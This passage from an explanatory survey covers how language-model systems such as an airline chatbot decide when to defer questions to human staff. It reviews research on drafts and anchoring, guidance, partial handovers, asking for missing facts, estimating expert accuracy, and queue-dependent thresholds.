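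| Model trained to abstain with a fixed penalty | Retrain the model | Retrain the model |

A calibrated grade describes only the chatbot, so the airline can keep the calibration curve and lower the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.65. This takes minutes, which also helps when a long queue makes deferral temporarily less worthwhile. The airline would have to re-optimise the thresholds in a cascade like that of Zellinger and colleagues, but the stored examples are enough if only the prices have changed.

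A model trained with a fixed penalty is the least flexible. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each penalty produces one balance between accuracy and coverage, so new error costs generally require retraining or a different model. The airline's new team is worse than the old one, so the airline needs the answers that the model has learned to withhold. Adding a threshold would not recover them because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can only reduce coverage. A threshold would help if the new team were better than the old one.

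In principle, a model that follows a threshold in its prompt would avoid this problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that one such model could be the best at every threshold. Terven and colleagues' trained models were far from that, because they responded only slightly to the prompt.

If the new team is better at some subjects than at others, the airline needs more than one new cut-off, so it has to grade the team's replies to each kind of question. Until it does, even a perfectly calibrated chatbot will hand over some questions it would have answered better itself.

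## What the human receives and what comes back

After the chatbot defers the bereavement question, the airline still has to choose what the employee sees and what happens to the employee's reply. Most deferral research assumes that the expert answers without help from the software and that the user receives that answer unchanged.

### Five handovers for one question

Suppose a customer writes, "My grandmother died last week. Can I still get the bereavement fare?" The chatbot has drafted a reply that wrongly says customers can apply for the fare after they travel.

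| Handover | What the employee sees | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The customer's message | Writes the whole reply |
| Model's draft | "I'm sorry for your loss. You can apply for the reduced fare after you travel." | Sends, edits or replaces the draft |
| Guidance without a decision | "The terms set a deadline for applications. The customer hasn't said whether they have flown." | Writes the whole reply with the relevant facts at hand |
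| Rest of a partly written answer | "I'm sorry for your loss. We offer a reduced fare to immediate family. You can apply…" | Finishes the reply |
| Request for one missing fact | "Do we accept applications after travel?" | Answers "no", and the chatbot writes the reply |

The bare question takes the employee the most time to answer, but it can't pass on the chatbot's mistake. A draft takes hardly any time if the employee just reads it and clicks "send", but a mistake they miss would then reach the customer. The request for one fact is quick and safe, but the chatbot can make it only if it can detect which fact is missing. If this chatbot has learned the wrong rule, it won't detect that anything is missing, so it won't ask.

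The employee's grade and cost in the deferral rule both depend on what the employee receives. In the airline example, the grade of 0.85 and the cost of 0.10 might describe employees who see only the question. If a draft halves their time, the cost falls to 0.05, and showing the draft is worthwhile as long as it lowers their average grade by less than 0.05.

### Whether a draft helps or misleads

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) raises two objections to ordinary deferral. Anchoring may lead people to rely too much on the machine's decisions, and when the machine defers, they face the hardest cases without help.

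Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians in nine US states nine descriptions each of hospital patients with severe breathing problems. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of these. They assessed the first three patients without a model's help. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11 percent of the total, because no real system would choose perfectly.

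The main results concern only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time on their own, but only 50 percent when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions reversed part of this drop. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians working without the software, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

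The message contained no medical information, and clinicians had to confirm beforehand that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition. Perhaps the other predictions played a part. A clinician who reads that heart failure is likely may look less hard for pneumonia. (The patients without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.)

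*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in a conservation task with two possible answers, that telling people about the deferral and showing them the prediction had separate effects on their performance. Simulations that combine stored human answers with a model's answers miss both effects, because the people who gave those answers never saw a deferral message.

Drafts are also more likely to do harm on deferred questions, because deferral tends to select the questions where drafts are weak. Suppose a good draft raises an employee's expected grade by 0.05 and a bad one lowers it by 0.12. Showing drafts then raises the average grade only if more than about 71 percent of them are good. The chatbot's drafts could meet that threshold overall, with 80 percent of them good, but fall below it on deferred questions. If only half of the drafts on those questions are good,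 showing them lowers the average grade there by 0.035.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) measures anchoring by how often people agree with a model's prediction, and hypothesizes that extra time helps people move away from a wrong prediction if they know enough to do better. But agreement alone isn't a sign of bias, since people should agree with a good draft. An airline could test for anchoring in its own staff by showing them the draft on a random half of deferred questions, then comparing the grades of their replies and the time they took with and without the draft.

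### Guidance without an answer

Banerjee and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to guide, in which the machine describes what matters in the case but never suggests a decision, and a human decides. They apply it to diagnosing lung disease from X-rays, where the guidance is a short text about visible signs.

The training method, SLOG, starts with a model that can already describe X-rays. A doctor scores a small set of its descriptions for usefulness. A second model learns to predict these scores, so the doctor doesn't have to read thousands more. The first model then trains on its usual objective plus a reward for descriptions with high predicted scores, and the cycle repeats.

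The published test covers only the model that predicts the scores. Banerjee and colleagues calculated those scores from existing radiology reports, not from doctors reading guidance, by adding 1 for each condition that a report confirmed and subtracting 1 for each that it ruled out. The typical prediction error was 0.1828, which they compare with a "variance" in the scores of 0.1817. The model explains about 82 percent of the variation if that figure is a variance, but if it is a standard deviation, predicting the average score for every report would have worked just as well. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) reports that a later guidance method led to better decisions in a simulation, with a larger user study still to come.

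Guidance may also be less neutral than it sounds. The sentence "The terms exclude requests made after travel" contains no decision, but it practically determines the reply. If the chatbot had quoted an outdated page, it could have misled the employee just as a wrong draft would have. Since a human decides every case, learning to guide can save time on each question but can't reduce the number of questions people handle.

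### Guided deferral of medical reports

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) combines the two ideas in a language model that handles the cases where it has high confidence and defers the rest to a human, along with written guidance. The main experiment used 100 radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower back. For each report, the model had to determine whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the spine, a total of 1,800 yes-or-no questions.

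A deferred case comes with the strongest reason to think the disorder is present, the strongest reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In the published example, the reason in favour is that the report describes a narrowed opening that compresses a nerve root, and the reason against is that the report never names the disorder. The model concludes that the disorder is possible and gives a probability of 60 percent. This is more than guidance in Banerjee and colleagues' sense, because the human also sees the model's conclusion and probability.

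Hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside provider, so Strong and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run locally. They had a 70-billion-parameter model write sample answers, and discarded those that contradicted the known diagnosis, rambled or made no sense. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the rest. With answers read from the text it wrote, the smaller model's F1 score, which penalises both missed disorders and false alarms, rose from 0.61 to 0.88. The larger model scored 0.83.

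The system decides which cases to defer by how far a probability is from 0.5. The probability can come from the written text, from a classifier on the model's hidden states, or from the average of the two. Strong and colleagues measured deferral by the accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over all deferral rates. With the hidden-state classifier, this average was 0.995 before the extra training and 0.997 after. There was little room for improvement because about 95 percent of the correct answers were "no".

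Those figures don't measure whether the guidance helps people, so Strong and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 20 biomedical researchers who didn't specialise in spinal disorders. Each answered the 30 questions the model was least certain about. When their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer; otherwise they moved on. All 20 became more accurate, and with guidance they did better on average than the model alone. Whether they changed an answer also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply giving in.

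However, the pilot can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of learning that the model disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, disagreement reveals the model's answer, and that alone may prompt participants to reread the report. A comparison group that saw only "the model disagrees" would have separated the two effects. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, no guidance appeared and the mistake went uncorrected. Participants also answered before they saw the model's answer, which protected them from anchoring on it. In the proposed system, the guidance arrives with the case, so a doctor could anchor on it. Strong and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians about anchoring.

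The order used in the pilot study would be a reasonable precaution for an airline on risky questions. An employee could first choose "yes", "no" or "it depends", then see the chatbot's draft. This takes longer than approving a draft, but much less time than writing a reply.

### Choosing what to attach

If guidance helps in some cases and harms in others, the system can learn when to show it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) gives the deferral rule three options: the model decides alone, a human decides alone, or a human decides with the model's guidance.

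The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read for 14 conditions, both with and without AI assistance. No radiologist had read every image, so the study pooled the readings into two artificial experts, one with assistance and one without. The model alone was 92.0 percent accurate, the pooled humans 91.9 percent and the pooled humans with assistance 92.3 percent. The best rule for choosing among these three options reached 97.5 percent and deferred 38.2 percent of cases. A rule without the assistance option reached only 92.0 percent.

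This is better evidence than the usual simulation because the human readings are real, but the size of the gain is puzzling. A rule that used only the name of the condition did as well as any other, and such a rule can only assign each condition to one of the three options. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rule with two options overfitted the small dataset, but that seems less likely for a rule that is just a list of 14 choices. Because readings were pooled, each "human" was also effectively a panel. The pattern held on two larger datasets (98.8 against 95.0 percent, and 96.9 against 95.3), but the guided readings there were simulated.

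The best information to attach may also depend on who receives it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) derives the best rule for choosing an answerer and a source of information together. For each answerer, the system finds the source with the lowest sum of expected loss and price, or uses no source if that gives a lower sum. It then adds the price of each answerer's time and picks the pair with the lowest total.

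Suppose a new employee would score 0.70 on the bereavement question without the relevant page of the fare rules and 0.84 with it, while an experienced colleague would score 0.85 and 0.86. If finding the page carries a deduction of 0.03, only the new employee should get it. After further deductions of 0.05 for the new employee's time and 0.10 for the colleague's, the new employee with the page scores 0.76, slightly more than the colleague's 0.75 without it. A rule that compared the two without the page would have chosen the colleague.

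In tests of fact-checking and fraud detection, the method had a slightly lower total of errors and fees than the standard alternative (0.576 against 0.584 in one fact-checking comparison). Models gave all the answers, so the tests can't show whether an extra page helps or hinders a busy person.

### Handing over part of an answer

Rayan and Tewari developed two methods for deferring only the doubtful part of a text. In token-by-token deferral, the model and a second writer share the work as follows:

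1. The deferral function reads the question and the text so far, whoever wrote it.
2. If its score is below 0, the model adds the next token. Otherwise the second writer does.
3. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

For a text of L tokens, the loss is

(1/L) × sum over tokens of [model's loss if the model wrote the token, or cost of asking if the second writer did]

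The penalty for asking can include the second writer's own errors. The model continues from each supplied token, so one correct word can prevent several errors. If the second writer supplies "before" in "You must apply before", the model is unlikely to then explain how to claim a refund afterwards.

The other method makes a single handover. The deferral function sees only the question and picks a position j. The model writes everything before j, and the second writer completes the text. The loss is

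loss of the model's opening + cost of completing the text from j

where the second term again includes errors as well as time. If j is 1, the second writer does everything. If j is L + 1, the model does.

The same reasoning works with sentences instead of tokens. Suppose the reply about bereavement fares needs four sentences, and the losses add up to 0.28 for the chatbot and 0.15 for the employee, as in the airline example.

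| Sentence | Chatbot's loss | Employee's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Condolences | 0 | 0.05 |
| Who can get the fare | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| When to apply | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| How to apply | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Suppose the employee's time adds 0.025 to the loss for each sentence, so that a whole reply adds 0.10 as before. Deferring everything then gives a total loss of 0.25. Handing over before the third sentence reduces this to 0.13, because the chatbot writes the two sentences it is good at. Deferring only the third sentence reduces it to 0.085. But handing over before the fourth sentence gives 0.325, which is worse than not deferring at all, because the employee takes over after the mistake.

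Rayan and Tewari tested both methods on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, where t5-small could defer to t5-base, a larger model of the same family. They also tested the single handover on the travelling salesman problem, which here meant finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities. A neural network chose the first cities, and Gurobi, an optimisation program, completed the route. Token-by-token deferral made no sense there because Gurobi needs about as long to choose one city as to complete the route.

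For each method, they plotted the loss against the number of deferred tokens and compared the area under the curve with that for random deferral. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the area.

| Method | News summaries | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that defers the whole output | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Single handover | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Token-by-token deferral | 7.6% | – |
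| Best possible | 15.5% | 100% |

Token-by-token deferral was clearly the best method for summaries. Simple thresholds on the model's confidence in each token also did well, with reductions of 5.1 and 5.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from deferring in small pieces. The 2.4 percent reduction from a single handover is weak evidence, because its standard deviation over five runs was 4.0. The rule worked less well when it could hand over at any token than when it chose from a shorter list of positions, since neighbouring positions hardly differ.

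Rayan and Tewari mention that a human could be the second writer in token-by-token deferral, but the job would be miserable. If a reply has 100 tokens and the system defers ten of them in different places, the employee is interrupted ten times, and each time she has to read the text so far and supply a fragment of a word. Their curves count only deferred tokens, so ten separate interruptions count the same as ten consecutive tokens.

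A single handover suits people much better, since finishing a colleague's half-written letter is ordinary office work. The savings would be smaller than in the example, though, because the employee has to read the question however little she writes. Suppose reading adds 0.06 to the loss and each sentence she writes adds 0.01. Deferring everything still has a loss of 0.25, but handing over before the third sentence now has a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.13, and deferring only the third sentence has a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.085. The published method doesn't let the employee change the opening, but she should be able to, because a good ending won't fix a reply that wrongly begins "Yes, you can".

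Deferring one doubtful sentence would probably suit an airline best. Rayan and Tewari leave the deferral of separate passages to future work.

### The human's reply as information

In all these arrangements, whatever the human writes goes to the user. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can waste what the human knows. In an airline version of the paper's example, the correct reply depends on whether the ticket qualifies for the fare, which only the chatbot has looked up, and whether the customer has flown, which only the employee can see. The four combinations are equally common, and each needs a different reply.

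The chatbot can rule out two of the four replies and must guess between the other two, so it is right half the time. The employee is also right half the time. No deferral rule can do better than 50 percent, because whoever answers is missing one fact. If the employee tells the chatbot that the customer has already flown, the chatbot gets every reply right.

Pugnana and colleagues call their method learning to ask. It uses an ordinary model and an enriched model that also receives the human's input, which may be an answer, a degree of confidence or a test result. With a limited budget of human time, the system should ask when

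model's expected loss − enriched model's expected loss > threshold

and the threshold is just high enough to keep the share of questions that reach the human within the budget. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats whatever the human said.

The researchers tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to tell healthy patients from the rest. No physician took part live, so the researchers simulated one by drawing a verdict at random in proportion to how many physicians had reported each condition. Learning to ask did no better than deferral when the enriched model received only this verdict, but accuracy was up to about 5 percent higher when the model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition.

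The system achieved that gain by consulting the human on 90 percent of the images, and it had to consult the human on at least 95 percent to beat both the human alone and the model alone. An airline wants help on far fewer questions than that. The richer input also has an advantage that has little to do with its detail, because the shares summarise the opinions of three or more physicians, while the verdict simulates the opinion of one. A single doctor who reported her own uncertainty might add much less.

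Human input can also be useful after correction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts numbers and can buy outside forecasts. Suppose a forecaster tracks changes in temperature well but is 3 degrees too high on average. Its squared error might be 10, of which 9 comes from that bias. If the system's own error is 4 and the fee for a forecast is 1, ordinary deferral, which uses the forecast unchanged, never buys it. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces the forecast's error to 1, so error plus fee is 2, half the error of the system's own prediction.

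The system has to learn the correction while it decides which forecasts to buy. Early corrections are poor, so a useful forecaster looks too expensive. If the system then stops buying its forecasts, it never gets the data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore allow for the error in corrections the system is still learning, and favour forecasters whose corrected value is still uncertain. The correction is a cubic function of the difference between the forecast and the system's own prediction.

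On one synthetic and three weather datasets, the system's total of error and fees was 1.7 to 7.3 percent lower than that of the best of seven methods that use forecasts unchanged. On two of the weather datasets, the system bought a forecast every time, so deciding when to ask can't explain the gain there. As the researchers raised the fee in steps to 50 times its original level on one of the four datasets, the share of cases in which the system bought a forecast fell from 96 percent to almost zero.

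The forecasters were models and simulated sensors, and two of the method's assumptions would be hard to satisfy with people. The first is that the right answer becomes known after every prediction, as the true temperature does, but an airline seldom learns what the ideal reply would have been. The second is that requesting an answer doesn't affect it, but an employee who knows that software will rewrite her replies may take less care over them or start to compensate for the changes. Free text also has no general equivalent of subtracting 3 degrees, though some corrections are simple. If one employee always forgets to mention the death certificate, the chatbot could add the sentence.

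### Asking for a fact or passing on the case

A system that can ask for information has to tell whether it is unsure because it lacks a fact that someone could quickly supply, or because it couldn't handle the case even with all the facts. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether language models can make this distinction.

The experiment used 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis. The models saw each patient with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence, which made 200 situations, and weren't told how much evidence was missing. They could give a diagnosis from a fixed list, request more information or defer to a clinician. A model that requested more information saw a list of the remaining questions, chose one, received the answer from the patient's record and then had to either diagnose or defer.

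The three models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra. In 137 of the 200 situations, they didn't all choose the same action. Qwen asked in 80 percent of the situations with the least evidence, and still asked in half of those with complete evidence, when the record had nothing left to reveal. Gemini gave a diagnosis 92 percent of the time once it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. (GPT ran with its reasoning turned off, and the others ran with their providers' default settings, so the models' temperaments may not be the only cause.)

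Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen's questions were good. In 105 situations, they compared the answer to the question Qwen selected with the answer to a random question.

| After one answer | Qwen's question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, among the diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own questions seem to have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, though even that difference was borderline (p = 0.052). They didn't make its diagnoses more reliable.

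In another comparison, Qwen could only diagnose or abstain on the same 200 situations, and it gave 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses. The published percentages imply that it gave 78 correct and 30 wrong ones when it could also ask for information. Its accuracy when it gave a diagnosis therefore fell from 77 to 72 percent with the option to ask. That option removed at least 14 of the original errors but introduced at least 12 new ones. Some diagnoses were lost because the experiment ended without one in the 25 situations where Qwen asked for information that didn't exist. A real system could reply that nothing more is known and let the model choose again.

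Yang and Wu couldn't tell how many of the deferrals were right because DDXPlus records each patient's correct diagnosis but not whether the model should have diagnosed, asked or deferred. Suppose Qwen defers a patient after seeing a quarter of the evidence. The deferral was sensible if a clinician would examine the patient and find the cause, but it wasted the clinician's time if they would have only the same few facts and guess no better than Qwen. To score the deferrals, Yang and Wu would have needed clinicians' diagnoses for the same 200 situations, a price for the clinicians' time and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

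## Human error and limited human time

The deferral rule compares the chatbot's expected grade on a question with the employee's, which is much harder to estimate. A chatbot can answer 10,000 old questions and have a judge model grade the replies overnight. Employees can't work that fast, so an airline will be tempted to assume the same employee grade for every question, such as the average of 0.85 in the airline example.

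That average covers all questions, but employees receive only the deferred ones. Suppose 80 percent of questions are routine and 20 percent are unusual. Employees score 0.90 on the routine questions and 0.65 on the unusual ones, which averages 0.85. The chatbot scores 0.60 on the unusual questions. If the system uses the employees' average, it values deferring an unusual question at 0.75 after subtracting a 0.10 penalty for asking. That is higher than the chatbot's 0.60, so the system defers. But employees score only 0.65 on these questions, so deferring is worth 0.55 after the penalty, and each deferral loses 0.05.

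The average can also underestimate the employee. The chatbot may score 0.60 on whether a delayed flight has left yet, while an employee who can see the departures screen scores 0.98. The rule therefore has to account for how hard each question is for the chatbot and for the employee separately.

To estimate how well employees answer, the airline needs their replies to the kinds of question it might defer. The same reviewers should grade these alongside the chatbot's replies, without knowing who wrote which. Emails from before the airline had a chatbot are a good source, because employees then answered everything. Estimates for each kind of question are practical, but separate estimates for each employee usually aren't. With 20 employees, four kinds of question and 100 replies for each combination, reviewers would have to grade 8,000 replies. If a deferred question goes to whoever is free,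 the team's average for that kind of question is the right figure anyway.

### When the human's answer is worse

Recent comparisons in medicine suggest that experts' answers often receive lower grades than one would assume. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda, who provide basic care in villages. General practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, as they might for a telephone advice service, and five language models answered the same questions. Experts then rated the answers to a sample of about 500 questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5.

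All five models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, which is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deferring a typical question from Gemini-2 to a general practitioner would therefore have lowered the grade by about 0.21 and raised the cost of the answer from a third of a cent to $5.43.

The clinicians' scores also depended much more on the topic:

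| Answers by | Best topic | Worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 3.99 (water, sanitation and hygiene) | 3.42 (family planning) |
| Senior nurses | 4.08 (maternal and newborn health) | 3.24 (family planning) |
| Gemini-2 | 4.63 (mental health) | 4.32 (water, sanitation and hygiene) |

The nurses' average score varied by 0.84 points across topics, which a single overall average would not show. But Gemini-2 scored higher on its worst topic than either group did on its best, so a rule that chose by topic alone would never defer to either group.

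In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps in Kenya. Doctors and five models answered 507 questions that nurses had written from their own practice, and family physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The doctors scored lower on nine of the 11 criteria. On the severity of possible harm, where a high score means little harm, they averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68. These results weaken the case for deferring medical questions to doctors for the sake of safety.

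The result depends on which doctors took part. More than half of the 51 had less than a year's experience, which is common in Kenyan primary care. The physicians who rated the answers had 10 to 16 years. A service that could defer to those physicians might do much better, but the study didn't test their answers. The doctors also didn't know the rating criteria. (Neither did the models, but their instructions told them to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya.)

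Rutunda and colleagues think their raters favoured long, structured answers, which may help explain why the models won. The Rwandan clinicians did well at leaving out irrelevant content but badly at including everything important, as one would expect from people who write briefly. Length doesn't explain every result, though. In *Evaluating the quality of expert‐trained generative artificial intelligence when answering tracheostomy‐related questions*, experts averaged 33 words per answer and ChatGPT-4.0 averaged 34, yet the experts scored 8.9 on a scale for patient information and ChatGPT scored 11.4.

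Outside medicine, contract law professors preferred Gemini's answers to their colleagues' about three times in four, as described earlier. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that members of the public and therapists rated models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every dimension, but notes that a model lacks accountability and professional oversight. An organisation might defer to a human for accountability and oversight even if the human's answer would get a lower grade, but it should then state that reason and not count the deferral as an improvement in quality.

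Whether deferring helps also depends on the model. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated plans for handling research data. They preferred GPT's plans to human-written ones, but found no clear difference between the human plans and Llama's. Deferring from GPT to the human writers would have lowered satisfaction on average, while deferring from Llama would have changed it little and mostly wasted the writers' time.

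None of this proves that deferral is useless in medicine. The studies compare averages, whereas a deferral system needs to know how experts do on the questions where the model is in doubt. Answering that takes a different experiment: pick the questions with the weakest deferral signals, have experts answer them, and grade both answers. (Picking the questions where the model's answer received the lowest grade would flatter the experts, because some of those grades are low only because the model or the reviewer had an unlucky day.)

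The questions were also unusually complete. Nurses in Rwanda rejected any question without enough information for a sound answer, and doctors in Kenya screened questions similarly. This removed cases where a human might know something that the text leaves out. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, patients and raters often found models' answers more complete, but physicians matched or beat the models on some specialised advice and advice that depended on context.

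### Finding the cases where the human is better

Suppose a doctor and a model diagnose the same patients. The model is right 80 percent of the time. The doctor is right 90 percent of the time with patients she has treated for years and 60 percent of the time with new ones. Half of the patients are new, so her average is 75 percent.

A system that uses this average will never defer, because 75 is less than 80. The average is perfectly calibrated, since the doctor is right on 75 percent of the cases, but it is too coarse to be useful. If the system estimates her accuracy separately for new and familiar patients, it defers the familiar patients to her, and overall accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent.

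Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their deferral rule divides cases into groups and uses a calibrated estimate of the human's chance of being correct, meaning that the estimate for each group equals the human's average accuracy in that group. Ignoring ties, the rule is the best possible if and only if no group mixes cases where the human is better with cases where the model is better. The groups can otherwise be as coarse as one likes. It doesn't matter, for example, whether the doctor is right 90 or 95 percent of the time with familiar patients, since both figures are above the model's 80 percent.

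Deciding when to defer becomes harder as the human's expertise becomes more specific. If a doctor is better than the model only on patients over 70 with heart trouble whom she already knows, the deferral rule has to identify exactly those patients. A rule that captured all of her strengths would contain so much of her knowledge that her own answer might add little.

Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the deferral rule both the case and the model's output. Otherwise the rule has to predict from the case alone where the model is confident. Madras and colleagues included the output in their original system, but most later systems don't. A chatbot's deferral function should therefore take the confidence signals as input along with the customer's question.

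Now suppose that the records don't show which patients the doctor has treated before, perhaps because some followed her from another clinic. The system can't distinguish a familiar patient from a new one with the same symptoms, so the best it can do is keep every case and get 80 percent right. More training data won't recover the missing 5 percentage points, because they depend on a fact that the system never receives.

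Hidden information doesn't always lead to worse deferral decisions. If the doctor were right 95 percent of the time with familiar patients and 85 percent with new ones, the system should defer both kinds, and it wouldn't matter that it can't tell them apart. The loss arises only when her accuracy is above the model's confidence for one kind of patient and below it for the other. This is likely in the cases where a human is most useful. A doctor who knows that a certain patient never complains will take his mild chest pain seriously, but she has no such advantage with a stranger.

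The proof concerns diagnoses from a fixed list, but most of the argument relies only on averages and so also applies to graded text. If a group mixes questions that the airline should defer with ones that the chatbot should answer, the rule will get some of them wrong. If the facts that distinguish the two kinds of question aren't in the chat, no rule can do better than the group's average.

With free-form answers, the airline must estimate both the chatbot's grade and the employee's, and either estimate can be too coarse. A wrong choice loses the difference between the two grades instead of counting as a whole error, so the groups need to be fine only where that difference is large. An employee without any hidden information can also earn the higher grade by writing a better reply.

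Nalisnick and colleagues point out that information the software never receives causes no special difficulty if a system combines the human's answer with the model's, because the human's answer carries some of that information. However, this requires a human answer on every case, which deferral is supposed to avoid. It might take less human time to let the human choose which cases to handle. A doctor can look down a list of twenty names and pick out the patients she knows in a few seconds. The workers on Taobao could make a similar choice.

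### Experts whose accuracy changes

An employee's expected grade on the same question may also vary with the time of day. Mou and Wynn cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy patients in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning.

Mou and Wynn therefore add time to the deferral rule. The model's side of the comparison stays the same, but the expert's chance of being correct now depends on both the case and when the expert sees it. In one version, each position in a working session, such as the 30th image, has its own deferral rule. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

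The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Simulated experts matched the accuracy of three real annotators as it changed over a session. Compared with a deferral rule that ignored time, the new versions raised the whole system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain was largest for an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply towards the end. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest could have been due to chance.

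Both versions also beat the time-blind rule on chest X-rays and on detecting hate speech in tweets, but these tests are weaker evidence about the size of the benefit. The researchers made up the decline curves for the tweets. For the X-rays, they took the shape of the decline from a study of tired radiologists and then exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart.

All three tasks are classification, so the expert's last answer is clearly right or wrong. An airline may not have a grade for an employee's reply until days later, if at all. But when Mou and Wynn withheld all feedback from the recurrent network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. An airline could get much of the benefit by grading a sample of past replies and adding the hour of the shift as an input to its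 deferral rule.

Feedback is more useful when the change is unexpected, for example if an employee comes to work ill. But if the system detects that her replies have got worse and stops sending her questions, it gets no new replies that could show she has recovered, so it may not start sending them again. Mou and Wynn suggest occasionally deferring to such an expert to check whether her replies have improved.

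The simulated experts perform worse over time, but their workload has no effect on their performance, so sending them more cases does no harm in the simulation. Real employees have limited hours, and each question they receive delays another.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

The deferral rule for graded answers assumed that employees have time for everything that reaches them. If they don't, the cost of asking is no longer a fixed number such as 0.10. Saketos and colleagues model this situation for a language model whose answers are right or wrong. Time passes in rounds, with at most one new question in each. The system either sends the model's answer or puts the question in a queue for human experts, who can finish only so many per round. It pays three kinds of cost:

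- a fixed amount for each wrong answer it sends
- a fixed amount for each question it defers
- a small amount per round for each question in the queue

The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with what Saketos and colleagues call the marginal cost of deferral. This is the price of the review plus the increase in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. The system should defer when

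error cost × (1 − model's accuracy) > marginal cost of deferral

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and the model is right 90 percent of the time on questions like this one. Sending its answer has an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1. If one more review has a total loss of 0.8, the system should defer. If a long queue raises that loss to 2.5, the system should send the answer, even though the answer is just as likely to be wrong.

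When the marginal cost is 0.8, the system defers answers that are less than 92 percent likely to be right. When the marginal cost is 2.5, the threshold drops to 75 percent.

The figures 0.8 and 2.5 could come from a cost of 0.7 for the employee's work on a reply, plus a waiting cost of 0.1 for each reply the employee has to finish, including the question's own. With no questions ahead, deferring costs 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. With 17 ahead, it costs 0.7 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.5. With two ahead, deferring costs exactly 1, the same as sending the answer. With three it costs more, so the decision changes well before there are 17 questions ahead.

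This simple sum leaves out later questions, which will have to wait behind this one. Saketos and colleagues include them by working backwards from the last round. At each round and queue length, they calculate the lowest expected loss from there to the end, with and without the extra question in the queue. The difference is the expected loss that the extra question adds by lengthening the queue.

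In a simulation with artificial data, raising the chance that the expert finishes a question in a given round from 0.2 to 1 raised the share of questions answered correctly from 77 to 99 percent. However, the average queue was never longer than one question. It was 0.74 questions at a chance of both 0.2 and 0.5, although accuracy was 77 percent at 0.2 and 89 percent at 0.5. A short queue therefore doesn't mean that an airline has enough staff. A well-designed system keeps the queue short by sending answers that it would defer if the expert had more time, so the airline will see the shortage only in the grades its answers receive.

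The rule also works for graded replies. The system multiplies 10 by the expected loss instead of the chance of an error, so a reply with an expected grade of 0.90 also has an expected cost of 1.

A more serious limitation is that the experts in this model are always right. If the employee in the example is wrong 5 percent of the time, those errors add 0.5 to the expected cost of deferring, raising it from 0.8 to 1.3. That is more than 1, so the chatbot should send its answer even when nobody is waiting.

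### Learning only from reviewed answers

In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues used self-consistency over 20 answers as the signal, which gives 21 levels, from no usable answer to complete agreement. The model's accuracy at each level is unknown at the start, so the system also has to learn it as it runs.

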